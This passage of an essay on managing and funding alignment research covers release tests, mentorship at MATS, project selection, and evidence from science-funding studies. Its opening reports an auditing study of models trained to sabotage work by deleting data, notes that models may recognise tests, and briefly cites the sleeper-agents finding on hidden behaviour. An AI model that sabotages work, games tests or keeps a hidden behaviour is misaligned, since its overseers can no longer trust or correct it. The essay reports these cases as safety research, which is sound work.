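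A company can make this decision without an agreed definition of alignment, because it only has to compare the new model with the old one on behaviour it cares about. But the result is a poor measure of research progress. A model can score worse because it is more capable and finds more ways to overstep, even while the alignment team's methods are improving. It can also score better because it recognises the tests. And a release test comes late and measures the combined effect of everything that went into the model, so a team lead cannot tell from it which project helped.

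Researchers can at least use auditing games to check whether a release test works. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a shorter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in the real audits, had two hours to tell them apart with help from an automated agent, and he identified all five correctly.

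The saboteurs were easier to detect because they didn't try to hide what they were doing. Even so, the agent alone exposed only one of the three. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, including statements that they intended sabotage, but lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and summarized thousands of conversations. Bowman found it by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself.

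## Mentors and team leads: weekly feedback on alignment projects

Marks complained that alignment researchers get little feedback on a project until they publish it. Mentors and team leads try to give feedback sooner by reviewing a junior researcher's results every week and helping to decide what to do next. Two experienced supervisors, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, have written about how they do this. Perez, who works at Anthropic, runs experiments on language models, for example to find out whether safety training removes hidden behaviour. Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team that switched from autoencoders to practical tasks. Both also supervise newcomers through MATS, a training programme that planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026.

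### How a project starts

In *How I select alignment research projects* (2024), Perez says he sometimes starts from a problem and looks for a method, and sometimes starts from a result that looks interesting and works out later what it is good for. He began one small project, on whether models know they are being tested, by trying questions on a model before reading much about the subject.

If a day of experiments looks promising, Perez writes up the results and asks colleagues for feedback. He also writes two-page proposals that describe the problem, a possible solution and the experiments he would run. The most useful objection at this stage is often that the project would not matter much even if it succeeded completely. He says people at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, are particularly good at pointing this out. With a two-page proposal, researchers can get outside criticism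 before anyone has spent months on the work, whereas Crick Week provided it only once a year.

Perez is wary of any project where one experiment takes more than a day, especially if the first experiment needs a month of preparation. But he thinks an idea as good as training models on human ratings can justify the effort, even though it probably took many months of skilled work to set up.

A commenter on the interview said this approach leads to mediocre projects. The commenter argued that someone who starts with what is quick and what other people are discussing will reliably publish, but that somebody else would probably have done similar work anyway. Perez replied that it depends on whether the field is short of ideas or of people to carry them out. He thinks some promising approaches get so little attention that one fast worker could double the amount of good research on them. He also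 said that anyone who considers the existing approaches unpromising should ignore his advice. This is a large concession, because many alignment researchers hold that view.

A researcher who has no problem in mind can consult Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025). It lists open problems that members of the company's Alignment Science team thought important, under headings such as adversarial robustness and AI control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it tried). One proposal is to build models with similar abilities but different personalities, then compare how they behave in unfamiliar situations. Another, which the team believed nobody had tried, is to automatically find inputs that a strong model understands and a weak one does not.

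Anthropic calls the list a "tasting menu" and says it does not describe what the team is working on. A newcomer can use it to learn what people inside an AI company would like others to do, which is otherwise hard to find out. But the entries are not ranked by importance, and all come from one team.

Many MATS fellows instead choose from projects pitched at a session that Anthropic runs at the start of the programme. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere present, and fellows then have about a week to try some of the projects before stating their preferences. From the second week, the person who pitched a project is its primary mentor and makes the main decisions about it. A week is long enough to discover that an experiment is impractical, but fellows still have to rely on the mentor's judgment that the project is important.

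### What leads ask for each week

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Perez describes his usual arrangements for projects outside Anthropic. He meets the researchers weekly and asks junior ones to post a message after each full day of work, saying what they did, what they will do next and what is slowing them down. He may not reply, but he can notice when someone is stuck or working on something unimportant.

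For the weekly meeting, Perez wants slides with plots and tables, some questions, and a ranked list of next steps. A supervisor who sees a plot may notice something the researcher missed, which is much harder when the researcher only describes the result. He asks for the list because supervisors know less about the details, so they find it easier to rank proposed steps than to think of them. The researcher also gets practice at choosing experiments, and the supervisor can correct the choice as well as the result.

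MATS mentors commonly give an hour a week, though those at ARC often spend two or three, and Nanda has given each pair of fellows an hour and a half.

Perez has researchers read raw examples before they measure anything. They send 10 to 100 messages to several models, look at the mistakes and improve the instructions. He suggests finding an automatic measure of what they are looking for once there are too many answers to read. That measure is a proxy, so it makes sense to keep reading some of the answers, as Bowman did in Anthropic's sabotage test.

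He also wants people to try the cheapest version of an idea first, normally in this order:

1. Ask a model to do the task in a chat window.
2. Add up to ten good examples to the request by hand.
3. Add as many labelled examples as will fit.
4. Generate many answers and keep the one that a scoring model rates highest.
5. Fine-tune the model on examples.
6. Train it by reinforcement learning, which takes the most computing and the most complicated code.

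An early step can show that a later one would fail. Suppose a team wants to use reinforcement learning to make a model explain things clearly. The team generates 100 explanations and rates them with a scoring model, and the one with the highest score is long and muddled. The team has learned, without a training run, that the scoring model rewards the wrong thing.

Perez advises keeping most experiments under about 16 hours, so that people can start one in the evening and read the results the next morning. One way is to test on fewer examples. He considers 1,000 fairly safe and 300 the minimum. With 300 examples, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and with 1,000 about three. A lead can therefore rely on a quick test to reveal a large effect, but needs a larger test to confirm a small improvement.

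Perez has also published rough weights for judging collaborators. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, setting the project's direction for 20%, clear communication for 5%, and everything else, such as being a good teammate, for 5%. With junior people he puts even more weight on execution, because he has usually set the direction himself. This is fair, since they control how fast they work but not whether he picked a good problem. But the weights date from February 2024, and AI agents can now run many of these experiments for a few dollars an hour, so direction should probably count for more.

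Some people think close supervision does harm. *What makes for good research managers, mentors, and leaders* (2026), by a writer at the London Initiative for Safe AI who signs as Austin, describes a team unhappy with a manager who asks them to write down each morning what they will achieve that day, report back each evening, and prepare slides for a weekly meeting. Austin thinks researchers need long periods without interruption, and that a manager's main task is to develop people, with research output second.

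The story is second-hand and about one team, but it suggests a limit on what leads should ask for in daily updates. Perez treats daily messages as optional, drops them for experienced people, and asks what is getting in the way. The London manager asks for a promise about the day's results, which nobody running an uncertain experiment can honestly make. A researcher who has to make that promise every morning will be tempted to choose safe tasks or hide failures. A lead can also check whether any of last month's updates changed what somebody did, and stop asking for them if none did.

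### When to drop a project

Perez says projects often get stuck making some progress without ever producing a clear result. Carrying on always seems worthwhile because it would achieve something. He finds it easier to stop if he keeps other promising projects in mind and asks whether one of them would achieve more.

He once spent about 20% of his time on a project in which paid workers wrote questions to test models for traits such as seeking power. Each round took about a week. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would get a language model to write the questions, and by the end of the weekend he had a set of working tests. His main project had produced some results, but he dropped it because the new one was much more promising.

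Perez does not recommend that junior researchers run two projects at once, because each project takes a fixed amount of time for meetings, reading and learning the code. He roughly estimates that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project contributes almost nothing, while one who spends 30 contributes about ten useful hours. A junior researcher with other ideas can instead discuss them with colleagues, write two pages on the best one, and then pause the current project for a week to test it.

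In *My Research Process* (2025), Nanda also tells researchers to be ruthless about dropping weak directions, but warns that people who switch constantly will learn nothing. Another reason for caution is that a new idea usually looks better than the current project because nobody has discovered its difficulties yet. A week's trial will reveal some of them, but not those that appear in the third month.

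The advice suits projects with fast experiments, but Perez recognises that some questions need thought instead. When his colleagues were deciding what kind of model organism to build, Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about which failure would be worth demonstrating. A lead who insisted on a new plot every week would have prevented this. His thinking partly led to the "sleeper agents" study, which found that safety training sometimes fails to remove a model's hidden behaviour.

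### Mentors and research managers at MATS

MATS gives each fellow a research manager as well as a mentor. A member of its London staff writes in *What I like about MATS and research management* that, by default, the mentor and fellow meet for 30 minutes a week and discuss only the research. The research manager helps with everything else, including keeping to goals, making good use of the half hour with the mentor, conflicts with colleagues, career plans and sleep. MATS itself, however, tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and says research managers also help with research strategy and stalled projects.

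This arrangement saves time for mentors, who are the hardest people to find. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that 95% of surveyed mentors said supervising one more fellow would have taken time from their own projects. MATS can recruit research managers more widely because they do not have to be active researchers. The London manager, for example, does not enjoy doing research at all. At Bell Labs in the 1990s, by contrast, department heads who managed people still ran their own experiments. A manager who cannot judge research may help a fellow work efficiently on a bad idea, so the mentor still has to check the work often enough to notice.

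Fellows that winter rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10, and their likelihood of recommending research management 7.9. The median fellow thought research management had added 10% to what they accomplished and gained them ten productive hours. But 10% of ten 40-hour weeks would be 40 hours. Perhaps the managers mainly helped people use their time better, or perhaps the fellows were guessing. The median fellow valued the service at $1,000, and the median mentor valued it at $3,000.

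### How far MATS's results can be trusted

*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that 446 fellows had taken part over four years and co-authored more than 150 papers. About 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded startups in the field. MATS specifies in another announcement that these percentages cover people who graduated before 2025.

An earlier survey shows how much such figures can depend on who replies. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), 78% of respondents said they were working on alignment, but only 46% of alumni had replied. The share among all alumni could therefore have been anywhere from about 36% to about 90%, depending on how many of the others were working on alignment. Some respondents also estimated the programme's effect more directly: 10% said it had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six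 months.

MATS also picks people who might have succeeded without it. It accepted 15% of 429 applicants for the research phase in the winter of 2023–24, and in 2026 it made offers to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants. Of the winter fellows, 24% said they would otherwise have done alignment research alone, and 13% with another mentor. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a much better measure of the programme's effect, and the roughly 63 people on the 2026 waiting list could be the comparison group.

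Mentors' ratings do little to show which parts of the training work. Mentors score fellows on subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. But MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* (2026) found that a single factor explained 60–69% of the variation in scores, depending on the cohort. A mentor who thinks well of a fellow tends to give high marks for everything, so the separate scores are of little use in deciding what that fellow should improve.

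MATS also found that information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. A coding test predicted who would be admitted but not how mentors later rated them. The comparison leaves out everyone who was rejected, and many of those admitted had very high scores, so coding skill may still matter. But the result suggests that MATS could stop using the test to choose between strong applicants.

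When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from the credential, which is useful to the fellow but does less to improve the field's research.

### Research stages and research taste

Nanda had supervised more than 20 papers when he published *How I Think About My Research Process* in April 2025. He divides a project into four stages. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, the researcher aims to gain information, starting from a question as vague as what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat. In understanding, the researcher tests specific hypotheses, such as whether the model stores a summary of the user's request at the marker that ends the user's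 turn. In distillation, the researcher reduces the findings to a few claims and collects enough evidence to persuade a sceptic.

Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should already have a hypothesis and an obvious next step when they are still exploring. They feel they are failing, although this early stage is normal. During exploration, a lead can usefully ask whether the researcher is learning enough each day, but demanding a firm conclusion would do harm. Once there is a hypothesis, the lead should ask what else could explain the results and whether a simple method does just as well. Nanda recommends that his fellows start writing a month before a conference deadline, because people often discover missing experiments when they try to explain what they found.

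All four stages require research taste, the ability to tell which problems and approaches are promising before the results are in. In *My Research Process*, Nanda uses the term more broadly, for the judgment behind any open-ended research decision, including which odd result to pursue and which experiment would be convincing. He thinks taste is mostly learned, and compares learning it to training a neural network on very little data.

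Taste in choosing problems takes much longer to learn than taste in experiments. A researcher who finishes one experiment each working day gets about 250 results a year, but may finish only two projects, and so gets only two chances to learn whether a problem was well chosen. Even those outcomes are hard to interpret, because a project can fail through bad luck or poor execution, and a successful one may turn out not to matter. In alignment, researchers may never find out whether a problem was well chosen, or an early judgment may be wrong, as people who took up sparse autoencoders in 2023 discovered.

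Nanda's main substitute for slow project results is a mentor's judgment. Before asking whether to run experiment A or B, a fellow should predict the mentor's answer and the reasons for it. If the prediction is wrong, the fellow should find out what the mentor knew or noticed, then paraphrase the mentor's argument until the mentor agrees the paraphrase is right. A fellow can do this several times a week, whereas a project takes months to produce results.

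He also recommends writing down predictions before experiments, keeping a log of why things worked or failed, and guessing a paper's methods and results before reading it. He suggests that people start with projects that give partial results quickly. Many of his mentees start out far too attached to flawed ideas, and seeing a few of those ideas fail tends to help.

A fellow who gets better at predicting experiments is learning about AI models, whereas one who gets better at predicting Nanda is learning how he thinks, which is valuable only as far as his judgment is good. A lead could ask for both kinds of prediction in writing and record them separately. If a fellow's guesses about the lead improve while the guesses about experiments do not, the fellow is probably learning to please the lead.

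### Refine and the search for independent thinkers

In 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture ran Refine, a three-month programme for people who wanted to do conceptual research. It aimed to create researchers with their own "radically different agendas" rather than ones who followed a mentor's approach. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* argued that newcomers who start out alone get almost no feedback, because the main way to get it is to ask other researchers and they usually don't know any. Refine offered them feedback without assigning them a problem.

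Adam Shimi, who ran the Refine programme, judged it a few weeks after the first group of five finished. According to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established ones. Of the other three, one was still developing an approach, one had found a way to help the field grow, and one needed more training. Shimi scored the result 0 out of 5 and planned no second group.

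He blamed the way he had run it. He had advertised in the usual online communities, so he attracted similar people and had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. Every participant was weak in at least one trait needed for independent work, such as generating their own ideas or coping with the difficulties of working independently. He also thought he should have begun with an overview of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in it.

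By other measures, Refine did well. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and other researchers thought the participants had come to understand the problem deeply. All the participants said they would highly recommend the programme. According to *Applying to MATS*, fellows in a recent round gave MATS an average of 9.4 out of 10. The Refine case shows that such praise is weak evidence that a programme has met its aim.

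Shimi deserves credit for using the standard he had set at the start, but his verdict was probably too harsh. Even if a good programme led one participant in ten to a completely new approach, a group of five would still produce none 59% of the time. Three months is also very short when Perutz needed 16 years to find a method that worked. The result is better evidence that new approaches are rare than that Refine's methods cannot produce them.

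Shimi also came to doubt the aim of training people to find new approaches, because it leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to whoever comes next. He thought that might be reasonable if there were plenty of time or if he had no ideas himself, but he had one and preferred to work on it.

### Whether mentors produce copies of themselves

MATS's usual method carries the opposite risk, that fellows will learn to think like their mentors. MATS selects mentors first, then lets them choose fellows who suit their projects. In the winter of 2023–24, 52% of the fellows' final presentations featured interpretability. Rocket and colleagues worried about this concentration because MATS had about 60 fellows in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, and they planned to reduce interpretability's share. *MATS mentor selection* says that for the following winter, MATS had advisers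 rate the mentors and chose some additional mentors partly to make the research more varied.

A few people's advice also reaches well beyond those they supervise. MAIA, a student group at MIT, lists writing by both Perez and Nanda as recommended reading for its alignment course. If both are wrong about something, many newcomers will make the same mistake.

The field is also short of people who can lead research. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, argued that this was the main obstacle to pursuing more approaches at once. Kidd, who helps run MATS, wrote that Redwood had shrunk partly because it could not train or hire more research managers, and that few new organizations had appeared despite great interest. Courses can teach engineering skills to large groups, but Kidd thought research leads develop fastest under a good mentor, who has a lot of unwritten knowledge. In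 2026, Austin reported that 80,000 Hours still considered the shortage of research managers a bottleneck.

Kidd answered the worry about copying with "Download, but don't defer", meaning that a fellow should learn the mentor's view well enough to find its flaws. Kidd gave three examples of research agendas that drew useful published criticisms from the mentors' own fellows. Perez has also seen people work with him, decide they disagreed with how he did research, and leave for something else. These examples show that a fellow can learn from a mentor and still disagree, but neither Kidd nor Perez says how often this happens.

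For most managers, the shortage of leads is the more pressing problem. A field with too few leads cannot pursue even the approaches it already has, and Refine gives little reason to think that newcomers would find better ones on their own. But MATS began running three fellowships a year in 2026, and some fellows will go on to become mentors, so any shared mistake will spread faster. A lead can guard against this with little effort by having someone who rejects the whole approach read each two-page proposal, and by asking every fellow, halfway through, to write the best case against the mentor's agenda.

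## What controlled studies say about these practices

Bell Labs, the Laboratory of Molecular Biology and DARPA are well known because they succeeded, and few people study places that had the same habits and failed. This leads to survivorship bias, in which a habit looks like a cause of success because nobody has checked how common it was among the failures.

Suppose 200 laboratories open in the same year, 160 of them let researchers choose their own problems, and one in 20 succeeds purely by luck. About eight of the ten successes and 152 of the 190 failures will have given researchers free choice, which is 80% of each group. Someone who reads only the histories of the ten successes will probably conclude that free choice works.

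Gilman (1991), in *Research Management Today*, presents Thomas Edison as a model manager because his laboratory did so well. Gilman also offers broader evidence that management matters. Among 145 companies in the late 1970s, research and development spending per patent ranged from about $100,000 to $10 million. But he notes that the companies differed in size and in what they wanted from research. The sample also included only companies that received at least one US patent a month, so it would leave out a company that spent heavily and invented nothing.

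The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) praises the freedom of the US energy agency's program directors and their active management of projects, but cautions that these features don't ensure success and that an agency could succeed without them.

To learn more about these practices, researchers need to compare similar people or projects under different rules. Several studies do this, though only two of those below used random assignment.

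### Long support for people

Perutz's backers paid him through years without results. The best-known test of that practice compares two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which is private, appoints scientists for about five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction whenever they like. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, typically funds a specified project for three to five years, and its reviewers often want preliminary results first.

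Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, checked that HHMI was as patient with its scientists as it claimed. About 16% of them lost their appointment at the first review, and 28% of the rest at the second. Recent output helped predict who passed the second review, but not who passed the first. Those who lost their appointment got two more years of support while they looked for other funding.

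The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and still needed grants from NIH or elsewhere. HHMI's scientists already had more highly cited papers, so the researchers dropped people who had no close match in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI's choices, and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

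An HHMI appointment is estimated to have raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and nearly doubled the number that ranked among the most cited 1% of their year. Appointed scientists and the comparison group had similar results for the first three years and diverged only after four or five, so a funder who evaluated the programme at year three would have seen little or no benefit.

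HHMI's scientists also published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. People who take bigger risks should have more successes and more failures, whereas a funder that had simply picked rising stars would expect fewer failures. HHMI's scientists also moved further from their earlier topics than the prize winners did.

But HHMI did not choose scientists at random, and its committees may have been good at spotting those who were about to try something new. It also gave its scientists generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. The study cannot separate the effect of patience from the effects of money, freedom and the detailed criticism that HHMI arranged. All the scientists were exceptional, so a funder of average researchers should expect a smaller effect.

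Azoulay and his co-authors open with a story often told in favour of patience. In 1980 NIH reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of the grant on it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the result. The co-authors acknowledge that the story may not be typical. People seldom hear about scientists who ignored similar advice and lost their grants.

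### Paying for early results

A laboratory experiment can assign people to different pay terms at random. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013), volunteers ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They got a letter in which the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district and said he had never tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe and price, so players who explored were likely to earn less at first. The groups differed only in how the experimenters paid them.

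| Pay | Players | Ended at the best location |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten rounds only | 47 | 80% |
| As above, but the game stopped after ten rounds if profits were too low | 71 | 45% |
| As above, with a payment to anyone whose game stopped early | 78 | 65% |

Players who earned a share of all profits mostly refined the old recipe. Players on a fixed wage explored more, but less systematically. 55% of the fixed-wage players kept careful notes of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on the last ten rounds.

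The threat of an early end removed most of the benefit of forgiving early losses. Ederer and Manso point out that this result depends on their threshold, which players could reach by following the old recipe. Milestones, including DARPA's, are therefore most likely to discourage exploration when a team can meet them with its existing method. A milestone that no existing method could meet might do less harm, but the experiment didn't test one.

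The game took about an hour. It differed from research in that there was a better location to find and every round ended with an accurate report of profits. Huang (2025), in *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, registered plans to repeat the game with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed the trial as ongoing in March 2026.

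The most successful scheme paid people for later success without penalising early losses. HHMI did something similar with a lenient first review and a stricter second one. A funder of alignment research can tolerate early failure by promising not to judge people for a few years, but rewarding later success requires some way to recognise it. A funder without one offers something closer to the fixed wage, which worked better than paying for every round's profits but clearly worse than the most successful scheme.

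### Whether review scores predict results

Most funders ask experts to score proposals. NIH converts its panels' scores to percentiles, with 0 the best, and funds applications roughly in that order. Economists matched 137,215 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008 to the papers, citations and patents that followed, and compared grants from the same field and year whose applicants had similar records. Grants with scores about ten points worse had 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations. The panels had therefore learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from the applicants' CVs.

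Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same records and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half would have a better score than one from the less-cited half about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

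Both results can be true. In the group that Fang and colleagues studied, grants that scored ten points worse received 96 fewer citations on average. But the standard deviation across the full set of grants was 574 citations, so a panel can learn very little about any single proposal from such a difference in scores. A funder that makes thousands of grants will gain from using the scores, but a panel that spends an afternoon deciding which of two good proposals should get the last grant is probably wasting most of that time.

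Both analyses cover only grants that NIH funded, so neither shows how the rejected proposals would have turned out. About 1% of the grants had scores worse than 50, and most of these were probably cases where staff deliberately overruled the panel. They tended to earn more citations than their scores would suggest. This is weak evidence for letting an informed manager make a few exceptions, and it provides little information about managers who make many.

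Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers pick the best fifth of proposals and that the funder then choose among them by lottery or according to its own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for one of its schemes.

NIH's panels judge work in fields with much firmer standards, so alignment assessors are unlikely to do better, though they can probably still reject weak proposals. A funder choosing among shortlisted applications, as UK AISI's Alignment Project did, would lose little by ignoring small differences in score. It could instead favour proposals that address gaps in a safety argument that nobody else is working on.

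### How reviewers mark unfamiliar ideas

A score also depends on who gives it. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues worked with an American medical school on a real grant competition for research on a hormone-related disease. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, which produced 2,130 scores on a ten-point scale. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities.

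Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did, a large gap given that scores had a standard deviation of 2.6. Reviewers were assigned at random, so differences between proposals cannot explain the gap. Boudreau and colleagues tested whether reviewers were protecting their own interests and found no sign of it. They think specialists notice more faults. If the competition had used only each proposal's closest experts, the average proposal would have moved by more than 30 places in the ranking.

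A funder should therefore be wary of comparing a specialist's score of 6 with an outsider's 7. If it can't give every proposal a similar mix of reviewers, it can at least look at how each reviewer ranked the proposals they read.

The team also measured novelty by counting how many pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised the score, but the most novel fifth of proposals did worse. Critics of peer review like to cite this result, though the evidence for it is weaker. Nobody can assign novelty at random, so the researchers had to adjust for the proposal's topic, its length, the applicant's record and much else, which they could do for only 689 of the scores. Moving from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.67 points with those adjustments, but by only 0.25 points without them, too small a drop to distinguish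 from chance. Boudreau and colleagues accept that very novel proposals may really have been worse on average.

The way a funder combines scores can add to the problem. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) points out that agencies usually take a simple average, and that novel ideas are less likely to get high marks from every reviewer. A proposal with scores of 9, 9 and 3 averages 7 and loses to one with 7, 7 and 8, even though two of the first proposal's three reviewers thought it outstanding. Alignment is divided into schools, so an average will tend to favour work that no school objects to.

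### Program directors who can overrule reviewers

ARPA-E lets individual program directors choose which projects to fund. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) used the agency's internal records to compare the directors' selections with those that ordinary peer review would have made. The directors tended to choose proposals that reviewers disagreed about, and they seemed to prefer those that reviewers had called creative. The projects' short-term performance did not suffer significantly.

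This is useful evidence that discretion does not have to hurt performance much. It is harder to say whether discretion also has benefits, because a disputed idea might lead to something important years later, which short-term performance will not show. There could also be a modest loss even when a result is not statistically significant.

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes how ARPA-E's staff can abandon a project they have already funded, or cut or extend its budget or schedule, whereas most public funders leave a grant alone once they have made it. In finance, this right to change an investment as information arrives is called a real option.

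Suppose a director funds ten projects at $1 million a year each for three years, and only two of them will work. If the director can identify four of the failures after one year, stopping them saves $8 million, enough to pay for two more projects in full. But the saving depends on recognising failures. In a field without agreed tests, the director might stop three failures and one of the good projects, which would halve the programme's results.

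The 2020 paper mainly describes what ARPA-E's staff did, so it is weak evidence on how the same projects would have fared if nobody had intervened. Start-ups that ARPA-E supported have also been compared with start-ups from less risky programmes. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, Goldstein said it was important to know that high-risk projects had not done worse. The agency objected that the comparison left out start-ups that grew out of university research.

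Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits research with a definite mission, on early-stage technologies, in areas where the usual institutions work badly. Alignment research fits that description fairly well, except that it is much harder to tell when the mission has succeeded.

### Whether a manager's connections help

Discretion also lets a manager favour friends. The preliminary paper *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation* (Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy, 2025) examines DARPA's spending between 2012 and 2019. It calls a grantee "connected" if the program manager had worked or studied there. For example, Matt Turek worked at the software company Kitware for ten years before joining DARPA, and Kitware then received money for a project he managed.

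Grantees with ties to their program manager received far more money, an average of at least $15.9 million each compared with at most $4.6 million for the others. They also had more patents and more citations to their patents three years after the funding began, whereas they should have produced less than the others if managers were simply rewarding old colleagues. The advantage remained when the researchers controlled for earlier patents, citations and DARPA funding. It disappeared when the same organizations worked on programs whose managers had no tie to them, so the quality of the organizations managers come from does not fully explain it.

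Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that managers know things about their former employers that an outsider would miss. This is plausible, particularly because the advantage was clearest for private companies, which are often small and have a shorter public record. But larger budgets could account for some of the extra patents. The data also cover only organizations that DARPA funded. If favouritism does harm, much of it falls on teams that never got a grant, and comparing funded organizations with each other cannot reveal it.

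Funders of alignment research, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, also rely on personal references. The DARPA results suggest that such references can be informative. The results are less reassuring for a small field, where the person who knows an applicant's work best may also share the applicant's mistakes.

### What the studies count as success

Nearly all these studies measure success by citations, patents or some other sign of approval. *Research Funding*, an essay in favour of grant lotteries, concedes that the question of what research should produce "does not have a simple answer", and then uses papers and citations because people can count them. Citations are a reasonable proxy in biology because biologists can repeat an experiment or try to use a result, so good work tends to collect more citations than bad work over the years. Schön's papers show that the count can still be badly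 wrong for a while.

In alignment, a citation shows that other researchers found a paper interesting or useful, but they may be wrong for the same reasons as its authors. Many teams worked on sparse autoencoders in 2024 and built on one another's papers. A study of funding that counted those citations would have rated the work's funders highly, shortly before one of the leading teams moved away from the method. Patents are no better, because a method for making models appear honest could be worth patenting even if it didn't make them honest.

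Findings about how people behave should transfer to alignment better than findings about how much they achieve. The volunteers in the lemonade experiment explored less when their pay depended on early profits, and they could see only their own results, not whether a better location existed. HHMI's scientists changed topics more than the prize winners did, and that finding doesn't depend on whether the new topics were good. Boudreau and his co-authors designed their experiment so that they never had to know which proposals were good.

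An alignment funder could run that last experiment on its own applicants. It would need to assign reviewers at random, record each reviewer's school of thought, and compare the scores that reviewers from different schools of thought give the same proposals. UK AISI's fund would have enough applications, since its first round drew about five times as many as the medical school had. The results would show how much an applicant's chances depend on who reads the proposal, though not which school of thought is right.
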